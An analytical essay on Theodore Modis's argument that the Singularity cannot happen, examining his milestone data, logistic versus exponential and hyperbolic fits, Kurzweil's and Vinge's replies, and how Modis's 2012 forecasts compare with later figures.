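# Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" and his dispute with Ray Kurzweil over exponential and logistic growth

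## The milestone data of 2002 and Kurzweil's use of it in 2005

"Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" is a chapter by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 Springer volume. In it, Modis disputes a forecast by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on technology. Kurzweil expects technical change to become so fast in the first half of this century that it permanently transforms human life, as people extend their intelligence by merging with machines. He calls this period the Singularity and dates it to about 2045. Modis holds that the Singularity cannot happen because every exponential trend is the early part of an S-shaped curve, which must flatten. Kurzweil replied to him in the same volume.

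In 2002 Modis published a list of turning points in the history of the universe and concluded that change was about to slow down. Three years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) printed the same list as evidence that change keeps speeding up. Whether the list supports either conclusion depends on how Modis built it and on some simple mathematics that is easy to get wrong.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

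A quantity N grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its present size:

dN/dt = kN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(kt)

The doubling time never changes. N becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date. Kurzweil has this kind of growth in mind. He writes that growth rates will remain finite but will look vertical to people without enhanced brains.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, M. The rate is now proportional both to the amount already grown and to the room left:

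dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M), which gives N(t) = M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

While N is small compared with M, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Growth is fastest at the midpoint t₀, where N reaches half the ceiling, and then slows. A plot of the growth rate is a bell-shaped curve, which Modis calls the logistic life cycle.

In hyperbolic growth the rate goes up with the square of the size:

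dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N(t) = C/(T − t)

Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and N becomes infinite at the date T. Mathematicians call that point a singularity, which is different from Kurzweil's Singularity, although the shared word has caused much confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats T as physicists treat such points, as a sign that the model stops working before T and that something left out of the formula takes over.

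### How 302 dates became 28 milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, asked how complexity has grown since the Big Bang. He conceded that nobody has a practical way to measure complexity, so he worked from the dates of milestones. His first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics replied that the choice could be biased. He then gathered twelve lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar (which compresses the history of the universe into one year), timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list from the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because the others had almost nothing on the twentieth century. Together the lists contained 302 dates.

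Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that lengthen logarithmically the further back they lie, choosing them so that each contained one cluster of events. He took the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. There are 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. The last four are the industrial revolution, modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (about 1900), DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy (about 1950), and the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome (about 1995).

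If buckets lengthen in proportion to their age and each holds exactly one milestone, the gaps between milestones will shrink by a roughly constant factor almost regardless of what the events are. Some of the regularity in the canonical list must therefore come from the sorting. The sorting probably doesn't explain all of it, since the thirteen lists show much the same trend when Modis plots them separately.

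To get from dates to complexity he needed one more idea:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

Modis reasoned that a milestone matters more if it brings a bigger change and if more time passes before anything comparable happens. He then assumed that all his milestones are equally important, arguing that he had kept only the biggest events and that these should be roughly alike in size. With importance fixed, the complexity a milestone adds is 1 divided by the gap that follows it, in arbitrary units. This lets him compare the Cambrian explosion with the acquisition of speech, or a galaxy with the Internet.

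It is a definition more than a measurement, because the procedure uses no data about organisms or machines, and "complexity" rises whenever the listed events are closer together. Kurzweil objected that a mass extinction is a milestone that can lower complexity. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, his review of Kurzweil's book, answered that by the next milestone new species have made the world more complex than it was before the catastrophe. He may well be right about extinctions, but his answer does not support the assumption that the milestones are equally important, and every number that follows depends on that assumption.

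### Two curves through the same points

The list covers some 15 billion years and its last gaps last decades, so no ordinary curve drawn against calendar time would fit. Modis used the milestone number, x, as his clock instead. He then fitted an exponential and a logistic life cycle to the 27 complexity values (28 milestones leave 27 gaps):

exponential: e^(0.7554x − 23.749)

logistic life cycle: Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))], with a = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and x₀ = 27.89

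Modis compared the logistic and exponential fits using chi-square, which adds up the squared misses after scaling each by the error on its data point. A decent fit has a chi-square about equal to its degrees of freedom, the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. The logistic scored 20.2 with 24 degrees of freedom and the exponential 28.3 with 25, which Modis translated into confidence levels of 70% and 30%. Both fits are acceptable. But an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the difference in chi-square can be used to test whether the logistic's extra constant improves the fit by more than chance would. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as 8.1 less than one time in a hundred.

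Modis's case for the logistic curve depends on a single interval and on the error bar he gave it. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024) notes that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point, which is the gap between the DNA-and-transistor milestone and the Internet. That gap is 45 years by Modis's dates, about 29 by the exponential formula and about 42 by the logistic. He had only one entry for each milestone of the last hundred years, so he could not compute an error from the spread between authors, and he says he assigned the average error arbitrarily. He also chose the milestones at both ends of the interval himself, and a different choice would have changed the result. Kurzweil's own list has the personal computer as a separate event fourteen years before the World Wide Web, and a milestone in the late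 1970s would have shortened the gap to one that the exponential fits easily.

Modis warned readers that the chi-square values cannot reflect every uncertainty, including the widely different dates that authors give for the same event and the approximation that milestones are equally important.

Turning the curves into forecasts takes one division. The logistic value for milestone 28, the Internet, is 0.0265. One divided by 0.0265 is about 38, so the next milestone should come 38 years after 1995, in 2033. The exponential value is 0.0744, which gives 13.4 years and a date in 2008. Later milestones follow in the same way, each gap starting where the last one ended:

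| Milestone | Logistic gap (years) | Date | Exponential gap (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 38 | 2033 | 13.4 | 2008 |
| 30 | 45 | 2078 | 6.3 | 2015 |
| 31 | 69 | 2147 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| 32 | 124 | 2271 | 1.4 | 2019 |
| 33 | 245 | 2516 | 0.7 | 2020 |

The 2002 paper gives the dates predicted by the logistic curve as 2038, 2083 and 2152, because Modis counted from 2000 although his last milestone was in 1995. From 2006 on, he counted from 1995.

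The midpoint of the logistic curve, milestone 27.89, falls at about 1990. On this reading, the rate of change peaked then, and big milestones will now come further and further apart. Modis used the curve's symmetry to put the end of the universe roughly 15 billion years from now. He also tried a list of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren, which a reviewer had pointed out to him, and got a midpoint around 1860. He called the agreement exceptionally good but also fortuitous. In both lists the midpoint sits at the end of the data (27.89 out of 28, 12.83 out of 13), so neither contains a stretch of decline. Modis therefore inferred the whole second half of the curve from a slight bend at the end of the first. He has kept to this reading, most recently in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), which fits the same bell shape to milestones from fire to artificial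 intelligence.

### An exponential that runs out of calendar

Under the exponential fit each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of e^0.7554, or about 2.13. The gaps go 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 and so on without end, yet their sum is finite:

13.4 + 6.3 + 3.0 + 1.4 + … = 13.4 / (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 25 years

Counted from 1995, that is 2020. Infinitely many world-changing milestones would have had to happen by then.

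So a curve that is exponential in milestone number is hyperbolic in calendar time. Because the gaps shrink by a constant factor, the time left until the limit at any milestone is about 1.89 times the next gap. The rate of milestones is 1 divided by the gap, so it equals 1.89/(T − t), which is the earlier hyperbolic formula with C = 1.89. Ord proves more generally that infinitely many steps fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Shrinking by a constant factor is more than fast enough, but steps that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shorten slightly too slowly, so their sum grows without limit.

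Modis wrote that, on the exponential, all future milestones would arrive within 26 years, and people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that can ever happen. He took this as a common-sense argument for the logistic curve. It is a good argument against following the exponential indefinitely, but a weak one for a peak in 1990, because a logistic curve with its midpoint several milestones later also avoids the absurdity. In 2006 Modis himself started from Kurzweil's notion of a "knee" in the exponential and put the midpoint at milestone 32.

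### Kurzweil's four graphs and Modis's review

The milestones appear early in Kurzweil's book, in four graphs on pages 17 to 20. Each plots the time to the next event against the time before the present. The graph on page 17 uses logarithmic scales on both axes and shows Kurzweil's own selection of events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Page 18 shows the same data with a linear time axis. Page 19 overlays fifteen lists of events. Page 20 shows the canonical milestones, and Kurzweil credits Modis with removing the "noise" from the lists. Kurzweil argues that the line stays straight whoever picks the events, so the acceleration cannot be an artefact of his own selection.

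This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the time from a past event to the next one on the list can't exceed the time from that event to today. So no point can lie above the diagonal, and a list that runs from the remote past up to yesterday will tend to slope down along it. Modis later raised a related doubt, that recent events stand out more in memory. But Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 mainly on the growth of computing power, not on these graphs, so rejecting them would leave that argument unanswered.

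Modis reviewed the book in the journal that had published his milestone paper. He wrote that all the data for these graphs came from two articles of his, which is too strong, because pages 17 and 18 show a list of Kurzweil's. His complaint about pages 19 and 20 is better founded. Modis had looked for independent sources but, by his own account, without much success. He supplied the dates for Boyer's list, which had none, and the thirteenth list consisted of his own guesses. He relied heavily on the other lists he had for both the dates and the guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's calendar covered the full span with dates, and the appendix to the 2002 paper shows that Modis had filled in the exact years even there.

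Kurzweil checked none of this and estimated no errors. He reached fifteen sets by counting as a separate set the average of thirteen others, which Modis had published in his second article. The average added no evidence, because those thirteen sets were already on the graph. Modis accused him of boasting of fifteen "independent" sources, though Kurzweil wrote only "different" in the text beside the graph. The faults in the data are also faults in Modis's forecast, but Modis had printed caveats that Kurzweil left out.

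Modis's other technical criticism in the review is of R², the squared correlation coefficient, which Kurzweil displays on his exponential fits. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. Modis drew steeply rising data points and a nearly flat line that plainly misses them, yet the correlation between the two is 1.000. The example is a little unfair, because nobody would get that line by fitting it to those points. But it does show that a high R² does not distinguish an exponential from the early part of an S-curve, which was the question in dispute.

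By this time Modis also had less confidence in his own statistics. He wrote that he still preferred the S-curve, but not only because it fitted slightly better, since there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". Without the fits, his case rests on the general principle that all natural growth is logistic. He predicted that the next milestone would come between 13.4 and 38 years after 1995, taking one end of the range from each curve. He also admitted that he got fed up with Kurzweil's book around page 150 and stopped reading. Kurzweil's section on why exponential trends end, and how remote he thinks the limits are, starts on page 433. Modis must have looked ahead, because he reports Kurzweil's concession that exponentials eventually become S-curves, but he says almost nothing about Kurzweil's argument that the limits are remote.

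### Korotayev's hyperbola

Neither man had tried the obvious curve. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, took the canonical milestones as Kurzweil had printed them, turned each gap into a rate (milestones per year) and searched for the date T that gave the best fit. He found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999. The formula is easy to read. Two hundred years before 2029, major turning points come about once a century; two thousand years before, about once a millennium; two million years before, about once in a million years.

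Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential and put the doubling time of the "paradigm-shift rate" at ten years. This is close to the hyperbola's doubling time of twelve years starting from 2005, but it fits earlier history badly. A rate that doubled every decade would have grown by a factor of about 10³⁰ between the years 1000 and 2000, whereas Korotayev's formula gives about 35-fold growth.

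Modis's warning about R² also applies to the 0.999. The data span so many orders of magnitude that the formula can miss individual gaps by a wide margin and still score almost perfectly. It gives a gap of 63 years after the 1900 milestone, where the list has 50, and 38 years after the 1950 milestone, where the list has 45. Moving T by a decade makes no visible difference to anything older than a few thousand years. The year 2029 therefore depends on the last few milestones, and Modis supplied the twentieth-century dates himself.

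Korotayev has a better argument. The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list of 20 turning points without knowing of Modis's. He used none of the same sources, and for long stretches the two lists barely correspond. Fitted in the same way, Panov's list gives a constant of 1.886 and a limit in 2027. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about the dates and choice of events in both lists until he saw the two formulas side by side. The match suggests that the overall shape doesn't just reflect one man's choices, although two people who both remember the recent past best could share a bias without using the same sources. The match doesn't make the date precise, since Panov's own calculation, by a different method, had put the limit at 2004.

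Korotayev reads 2029 as marking a turn towards slower change, not an explosion, and he thinks the turn began some decades earlier. He bases this on world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population had followed a hyperbola since the year 1, and that the curve would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth had departed from the curve by the early 1970s and has since looked increasingly logistic. Korotayev expects the milestones to do the same, because he sees the two hyperbolas as parts of one process in which more people means more inventors, and more inventions feed more people. If population has stopped accelerating, invention should too.

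The fitted curve can't settle this, since it implies only that the old pattern must break down before T. The answer depends on whether the link between people and inventions lasts. Kurzweil had already denied that it will. In reply to the objection that change must at some point become too fast for humans to follow, he said that nonbiological intelligence will take over the work and keep the trend going. An intermediate outcome is also possible. Ord points out that when each round of improvement has some minimum duration, hyperbolic growth can give way to a fast but steady exponential, and level off only much later.

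## The 2012 chapter and Kurzweil's reply

Modis (2012) begins *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* with what he regards as a general law, that every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. His examples include rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumours and the sales of a successful product. He doesn't discuss the milestones until near the end.

Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth ends. But it doesn't have to end in a logistic curve, since a population can also crash, and growth can speed up again after slowing. Modis needs the logistic curve in particular because he uses it to estimate how much growth remains.

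### How far away the ceiling can be

Modis asked at what point an S-curve has fallen so far below its exponential that nobody could confuse the two. Let p be the penetration, the share of the ceiling M already reached. Far back in time, the logistic M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))) is almost the same as the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). Because p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))), the term e^(a(t − t₀)) equals p/(1 − p). So when the S-curve stands at Mp, the exponential stands at Mp/(1 − p), and the gap as a share of the S-curve's current value is

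[Mp/(1 − p) − Mp] / Mp = p/(1 − p)

This comes to 11% at a penetration of 10%, 15% at 13%, 33% at 25% and 100% at the midpoint. Modis's table has the same numbers, but he mislabels them as fractions of the final ceiling. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap is p²/(1 − p), which is 2% at a penetration of 13% and doesn't reach 15% until about 32%. Anyone who took his label literally would conclude from a 15% gap that the ceiling is about three times today's level.

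Modis's reasoning works once the label is corrected. He assumes that most people would notice a 15% gap between the exponential and logistic curves. The gap reaches that size at 13% penetration, when the ceiling is 7.7 times the present level (1/0.13), which he gives as about 7. So if an exponential still fits well, growth of at least sevenfold remains. The ceiling could be much higher. If it were a million times today's level, the gap would be about one part in a million, too small to detect in real data. Ord similarly argues that, outside the simplest model, returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode.

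Even the minimum is slightly too high. The calculation uses the exponential from which the S-curve started, but a forecaster has only an exponential fitted to the data so far, which will tilt to follow the data. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative US oil production well up to 1951, when the S-curve had already reached about 20% of its ceiling. That would leave room for about fivefold growth instead of sevenfold.

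### Putting a number on the knee

To get a maximum, Modis turned to Kurzweil's "knee". In his 2006 review, he had shown that an exponential has no knee by drawing the same curve at four vertical scales, which moved the apparent bend from time 70 to time 7. In the chapter he nevertheless defines the knee as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society, and he concedes that this definition is subjective. He then argues, by analogy with infant mortality, that the knee can't occur below about 10% of the ceiling. A rabbit can eat a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree, or a bigger animal can step on it.

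He supports this with three cases, which he had also used in 2006:

| Case | Knee in the 2006 review | Knee in the 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative US oil production | 10% of ceiling | 7% |
| Transistors per microprocessor | about 3% | 12.5% |
| World population | 28%, or 8% on an earlier date | 8% |

In 2006, Modis concluded that the ceiling is less than 30 times the level at the knee, then loosened this to less than 100 times to be safe. *There Will Be No Singularity*, a synopsis he wrote before the chapter, put the remaining growth at 7 to 10 times. The chapter puts it at "at most 14" times, based on the 7% figure for oil.

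Modis changed the table's figures for oil and population. For oil, he moved a circle on a graph, and in 2012 he justified its position by saying that cars had replaced almost all horses by the early 1930s. For population, he had originally preferred 1950, which gives 28%, and had mentioned an earlier date as the view of some historians. In 2012 he kept only the earlier date and confused it. He writes that the population explosion began in the middle of the 19th century, but his 8% matches the 700 million people of the mid-17th. The 1.2 billion people of 1850 would be about 13% of the nine billion he expected as a ceiling.

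Transistors are the case closest to Kurzweil's argument. Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Modis placed the knee at the present day in both 2006 and 2012. In 2006 he quoted Moore as expecting five more doublings, and in 2012 as expecting three more, so the knee rose from about 1/32 of the ceiling to 1/8 simply because time had passed. Modis took the ceiling from Moore's expectation rather than from the data, and he constrained his fitted curve to flatten by the late 2020s.

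I wouldn't trust a maximum built this way even with better cases, because a thing's actual size matters to society, not the share of its eventual size it has reached.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, illustrates this with the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. When it doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater even though the curve looked the same.

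Modis also supplies a counterexample himself later in the chapter, where he fits an S-curve to two thousand years of population data and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also cites the physicist Cesare Marchetti's calculation that the Earth could support a trillion. The seven billion people alive in 2012 were less than 1% of either number. If Modis takes those ceilings seriously, he has to accept that a process can transform the world long before it reaches 10% of its ceiling.

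### S-curves inside S-curves

Kurzweil's main defence is that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off, so a chain of S-curves can add up to a lasting exponential. Modis answers that such chains are "fractal", meaning that the small S-curves make up a larger one, which also levels off. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements in four phases over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways in three waves.

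He also worked out how the small curves should change as the large one fills up. They are longest around its midpoint and shorter towards both ends:

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Saturation of the large curve, first half | Saturation, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Modis imagines a labourer loading boxes at a computer manufacturer who notices that product names change three times as often as they used to. The labourer could deduce from this that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis applied the same method to the release dates of Microsoft Windows.

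The method works only if the longest life cycle is already in the past, and nobody can be sure of that while the process is still running. It also assumes the large S-curve that it is supposed to detect. Kurzweil takes shorter cycles as a sign of acceleration, and Modis does much the same with his milestones, which are closest together at the peak of change. The two methods do not strictly contradict each other, because the small S-curves vary in size, whereas Modis assumes that the milestones are equally important. But a forecaster who sees products or inventions arriving faster needs other evidence to decide which method applies.

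The combined growth of a series of technologies can also have a different shape from the growth of each one. Suppose each technology follows an S-curve, with a ceiling r times as high as the last, and arrives T years after it. The total then grows by a factor of r every T years, which is exponential growth. If the ceilings rise by equal amounts instead, the total grows linearly. It levels off only if the additions shrink towards zero, and Modis gives no evidence that they are shrinking in computing as a whole. He expects lulls between S-curves, but a successor that starts early enough can fill the gap.

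Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, had set out when a logistic forecast is justified. A well-defined "species" that can multiply should be competing for a limited resource or, failing that, the data should already follow a large section of an S-curve. He thought the method suited the Soviet Union better than the United States, because the Soviet mix of cultures stayed much the same while America kept absorbing new people. By that test, computing looks more like the United States, since it has gone from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil makes nearly the same distinction. He had written in his book that S-curves are typical when a system of fixed complexity, such as a species, multiplies in a niche, and that evolution across many designs can grow beyond them.

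### Society as a regulator

Modis next argues that society restrains runaway trends without anyone planning it. US deaths in car accidents rose exponentially in the early twentieth century, then fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 people for some sixty years from the mid-1920s, while cars, roads and laws changed enormously. He thinks Ralph Nader, who campaigned for car safety in the 1960s, unwittingly helped maintain this balance, and that someone else would have done so if Nader had not. Similarly, he suggests that the environmentalists who opposed nuclear power were reacting to how much faster it had gained market share than coal, oil or gas. He attributes slower population growth mainly to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than have children.

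Modis's best evidence is a forecast about AIDS. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all US deaths, when others feared a catastrophe. The figures for the following decade matched his forecast. This is a success for the S-curve, but it doesn't establish that "subconscious collective concern" caused the leveling off. An epidemic can also slow down because people change their habits or because it runs out of people who are easy to infect.

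The theory is hard to refute, because Modis counts both a steady death rate and a campaign to lower it as regulation. When car deaths fell after 1980, he attributed this to people flying instead. The car example also works against his conclusion, because society held the death rate steady while the number of cars kept growing. It limited the harm without limiting the technology. Computing could likewise grow without restraint if people contained the damage.

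### Bodies and brains

Modis then argues against the possibility that machines will overtake people. He thinks demand for computing power will disappear, as demand for thinner pocket calculators did, long before computing reaches Kurzweil's ultimate figures. Even with unlimited power, he says, machines would rival only "cerebral" intelligence. Human bodies also grow, reproduce, heal and fight disease, and nobody fully understands how. In his view, people would not give machines that knowledge together with the power to overtake them. Machines trying to discover it themselves would need bodies to do the research, but building and maintaining those bodies would require that same knowledge.

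If this last step were valid, people could never have begun to study biology, since they had no understanding of their own bodies when they started. A robot needs a working body, and engineers can build one without knowing how an immune system works. Modis's assumption that people would withhold dangerous abilities is more plausible, but he offers no argument that every developer would do so. He adds that the most intelligent people are generally not the richest or most powerful, but a comparison within one species is weak evidence about a machine whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

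### Whether the acceleration is an effect of memory

In an afterthought, Modis raised a doubt about his own data as well as Kurzweil's. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He thought the whole exponential pattern could be explained by people remembering recent events more vividly than old ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had asked the same question earlier, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He described intervals between notable events that seemed to converge within decades, then wondered whether this was a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

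Forgetting could make change appear to accelerate even if important events happened at a constant rate. Suppose the share of events that people remember is inversely proportional to the time elapsed. A list of remembered events will then have a density of C/(T − t), where T is the date of the list. This is the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the milestones, with a T close to the present. The technology writer Kevin Kelly similarly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be happening then. Kurzweil replied that a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot validly be extended, and that the charts show only that change has accelerated. He is right about the extension, but the memory objection concerns the acceleration itself. Lists from different centuries would be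 a better test, because if the memory explanation is right, T should move with the date of the list.

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that he got the passage into the book over the editor's "vehement objections". He still sees some truth in it but no longer thinks it undermines his forecast. He argues that the greatest milestones should survive in memory, and that his fit depends mostly on the six latest, which date from the Renaissance onwards and are too recent for events of that size to have been forgotten. He also thinks recent milestones are unlikely to have gone unnoticed, since people recognised the importance of most of them at once. This is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the opposite error, overrating what is new, which was the point of the Facebook story. People who overrate new things would also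 be expected to see them as important at once.

### What Kurzweil and Vinge replied

In a reply printed after Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil accuses him of attacking a straw man with ideas borrowed from Kurzweil's own book. Five sections of the book discuss S-curves. Each technology, or "paradigm", grows slowly, then explosively, then levels off, and the pressure to improve further produces a successor. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and transistors replaced them. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to succeed Moore's law in the same way.

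Kurzweil says his law of accelerating returns covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, not GDP, car accidents, AIDS, population or nuclear power. He argues that communication should be measured in bits, or bits per constant dollar, rather than Internet users, because the number of people doing anything must saturate. Transistors per chip are only part of one computing paradigm, so he takes calculations per second per constant dollar as the basic measure of computing. By his data, updated to 2008, this measure had grown for over a century and its growth was still speeding up. From the matter and energy needed to process a bit, he calculates that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it already had.

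Kurzweil also denies that he equates intelligence with speed of calculation. About a hundred pages of the book deal with software, and a major chapter with reverse-engineering the brain. He gives an example from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. This is a single benchmark, but it shows that better algorithms can extend what computers can do even if chips reach a limit.

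Much of Kurzweil's reply is good. Modis had used transistor counts to stand for computing in general, and his evidence on car deaths is irrelevant to the cost of a calculation. Kurzweil is less fair when he says that Modis essentially ignored the passages on S-curves, because Modis had reported both the eventual limits and the chains of technologies. Modis also had a reason to choose GDP and the Internet, since Kurzweil's book has graphs of both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic of Kurzweil's timetable, lists economic output and Internet hosts among the exponentials that Kurzweil plots. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he also credits Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential is a sigmoid "(or some other curve) in disguise".

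Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, added a short comment. He liked the "cosmic reach" of Modis's essay and called himself an extreme techno-optimist. He defined the Singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so for him the critical question was how much computing and what software that requires, and whether progress will provide them. He thought a future without a Singularity might be the strangest outcome of all, one in which people would finally have time to tidy up old software.

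Vinge's question points to a gap in Modis's main argument. Growth can pass a threshold before it levels off, so Modis would have to show that the ceiling is too low, not just that there is one. Kurzweil had estimated that simulating all regions of the human brain takes at most 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Modis expected computing power to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate 10⁵⁰, but even 10²⁵ would be a billion times what a brain requires. His case then depends on his arguments about software, bodies and society, which are his weakest.

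### The unmeasured ceiling

Kurzweil dismisses the nested S-curves as irrelevant, but his trillionfold limit is itself the ceiling of an enclosing curve. Physics sets that ceiling, and growth could stop far below it for lack of money, demand or workable designs. In his answer to Kelly, he had accepted a stricter condition, that an exponential trend may be extended only if the technologies to support it are available and will not saturate. Earlier successions of technologies met this condition, but they don't guarantee that the next one will.

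The lower estimate, sevenfold growth, is about three doublings, and the higher, trillionfold growth, is about forty. If computing doubled every year from 2012 without slowing, it would reach the first limit around 2015 and the second around 2052. Kurzweil's date of 2045 falls between them, so his forecast depends on where the actual limit is.

Modis had no measurement of it either. In the 2006 review he had treated price-performance as the ratio of two logistic curves, with processor performance rising and cost falling. That doesn't produce a ceiling by itself. If performance follows M/(1 + e^(−at)) and cost follows C/(1 + e^(bt)), then

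performance/cost = (M/C) × (1 + e^(bt))/(1 + e^(−at))

Once performance has levelled off, the ratio still grows exponentially at rate b, because the cost keeps falling towards zero. It levels off only if cost has a floor above zero. Materials and energy make such a floor likely, but neither man settled the empirical question of how high it is.

Modis warned in 2007 that every program for fitting S-curves is biased towards a low ceiling. Even with data covering half the curve and errors of about 10% on each point, he put the uncertainty on the ceiling at 20% either way, at 95% confidence. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, although he had tried to correct for the bias. Kurzweil's price-performance data had no visible bend, so they could not have supported even a rough estimate of the ceiling.

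In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), who study politics at Georgetown University, conclude that faith in S-curves needs the same scrutiny as faith in exponentials. They accept logistic growth for something with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the Internet, though even there Modis set the ceiling for the United States too low. They argue that the history of technology has no such maximum, and that to fit an S-curve to it, Modis has to treat very different processes as one kind of natural growth, and so assumes what he is trying to explain.

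## How the trends Modis expected to level off have moved since 2012

In the 2012 chapter, Modis listed trends he thought were already levelling off or soon would. Enough time has passed to check most of them. He printed some of his curves only as graphs, so the values read from them are approximate.

| Trend | Modis's forecast | Recent figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, US | Ceiling of 72%, already reached | 94.7% of people in 2024 | Ceiling too low |
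| Internet users, EU | Not much above 67% | 94% of people aged 16 to 74 in 2025 | Ceiling too low |
| Internet users, rest of the world | From 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | At least 55% in 2020, about 73% in 2026 | Ceiling too low |
| Transistors per microprocessor | At most 8 times the 2012 level (about 25 billion), flat by the late 2020s | 92 billion on one die (2023), 184 billion on two joined dies (2025) | Level too low, date still open |
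| US real GDP | Growth slowing progressively from 2013 | 2.4% a year in 2012–2024, against 1.8% in 2000–2012 | Wrong so far |
| Windows | Ever shorter version lifetimes after XP, an end by the late 2020s | Windows 10 lasted longer than XP | Lifetimes wrong, end date still open |
| Cumulative US oil production | About 10 billion more barrels in 2012–2024 (approximate, partly from a graph) | About 50 billion barrels | Wrong |
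| World population | Flattening at about 9 billion (approximate, from a graph) | 8.3 billion in 2026, with a projected peak of about 10.3 billion | Shape right so far, ceiling probably too low |

### Internet users

Modis's ceilings for Internet use in the US and the EU were the levels reached around 2010. In that year, 71.7% of people in the US used the Internet, according to World Bank data republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (FRED, *Internet users for the United States*). The EU figure was 67%, according to Eurostat data republished by Trading Economics. Modis thought that the countries ready for the Internet had filled their niche. He also expected use to stay somewhat lower in Europe than in the US because he thought European society accepts less change, citing the facts that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon. But according to Eurostat's *Digital economy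 and society statistics*, 94% of people in the EU in 2025 had used the Internet in the previous three months, about the same as the American figure.

Most of the plateau in the World Bank's US series for internet use was probably an effect of how the figures were put together. The series stays between about 70% and 75% from 2007 to 2015, with the sort of wobble that Modis expected near a ceiling, and then jumps to 85.5% in 2016. This looks like a plateau followed by a new S-curve, which would give Modis some support, but a rise of 11 points would mean some 35 million Americans going online in a single year. Pew Research Center, which has surveyed American adults since 2000, found no such jump. Its figure rose from 74% in 2007 to 83% in 2012, 86% in 2015 and 88% in 2016.

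Pew's figures by age help explain why Modis put the ceiling so low. A single curve for the whole country combines groups at very different stages of adoption. In 2010, 92% of adults under 30 were online, so that group was close to saturation, but only 43% of people aged 65 and over were. By 2026 the older group had reached 89%.

Internet use outside the US and the EU can be estimated roughly from global figures. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Statistics* that 6 billion people were online in 2025, about 1.3 billion more than in 2020, which puts the 2020 total at 4.7 billion. Even if all 780 million people in the US and the EU were online in 2020, so were 3.9 billion of the other 7 billion, or about 55%. The same calculation with the figures from ITU (2026) gives about 73% for 2026. Africa, the least connected region in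 ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), had reached 36%.

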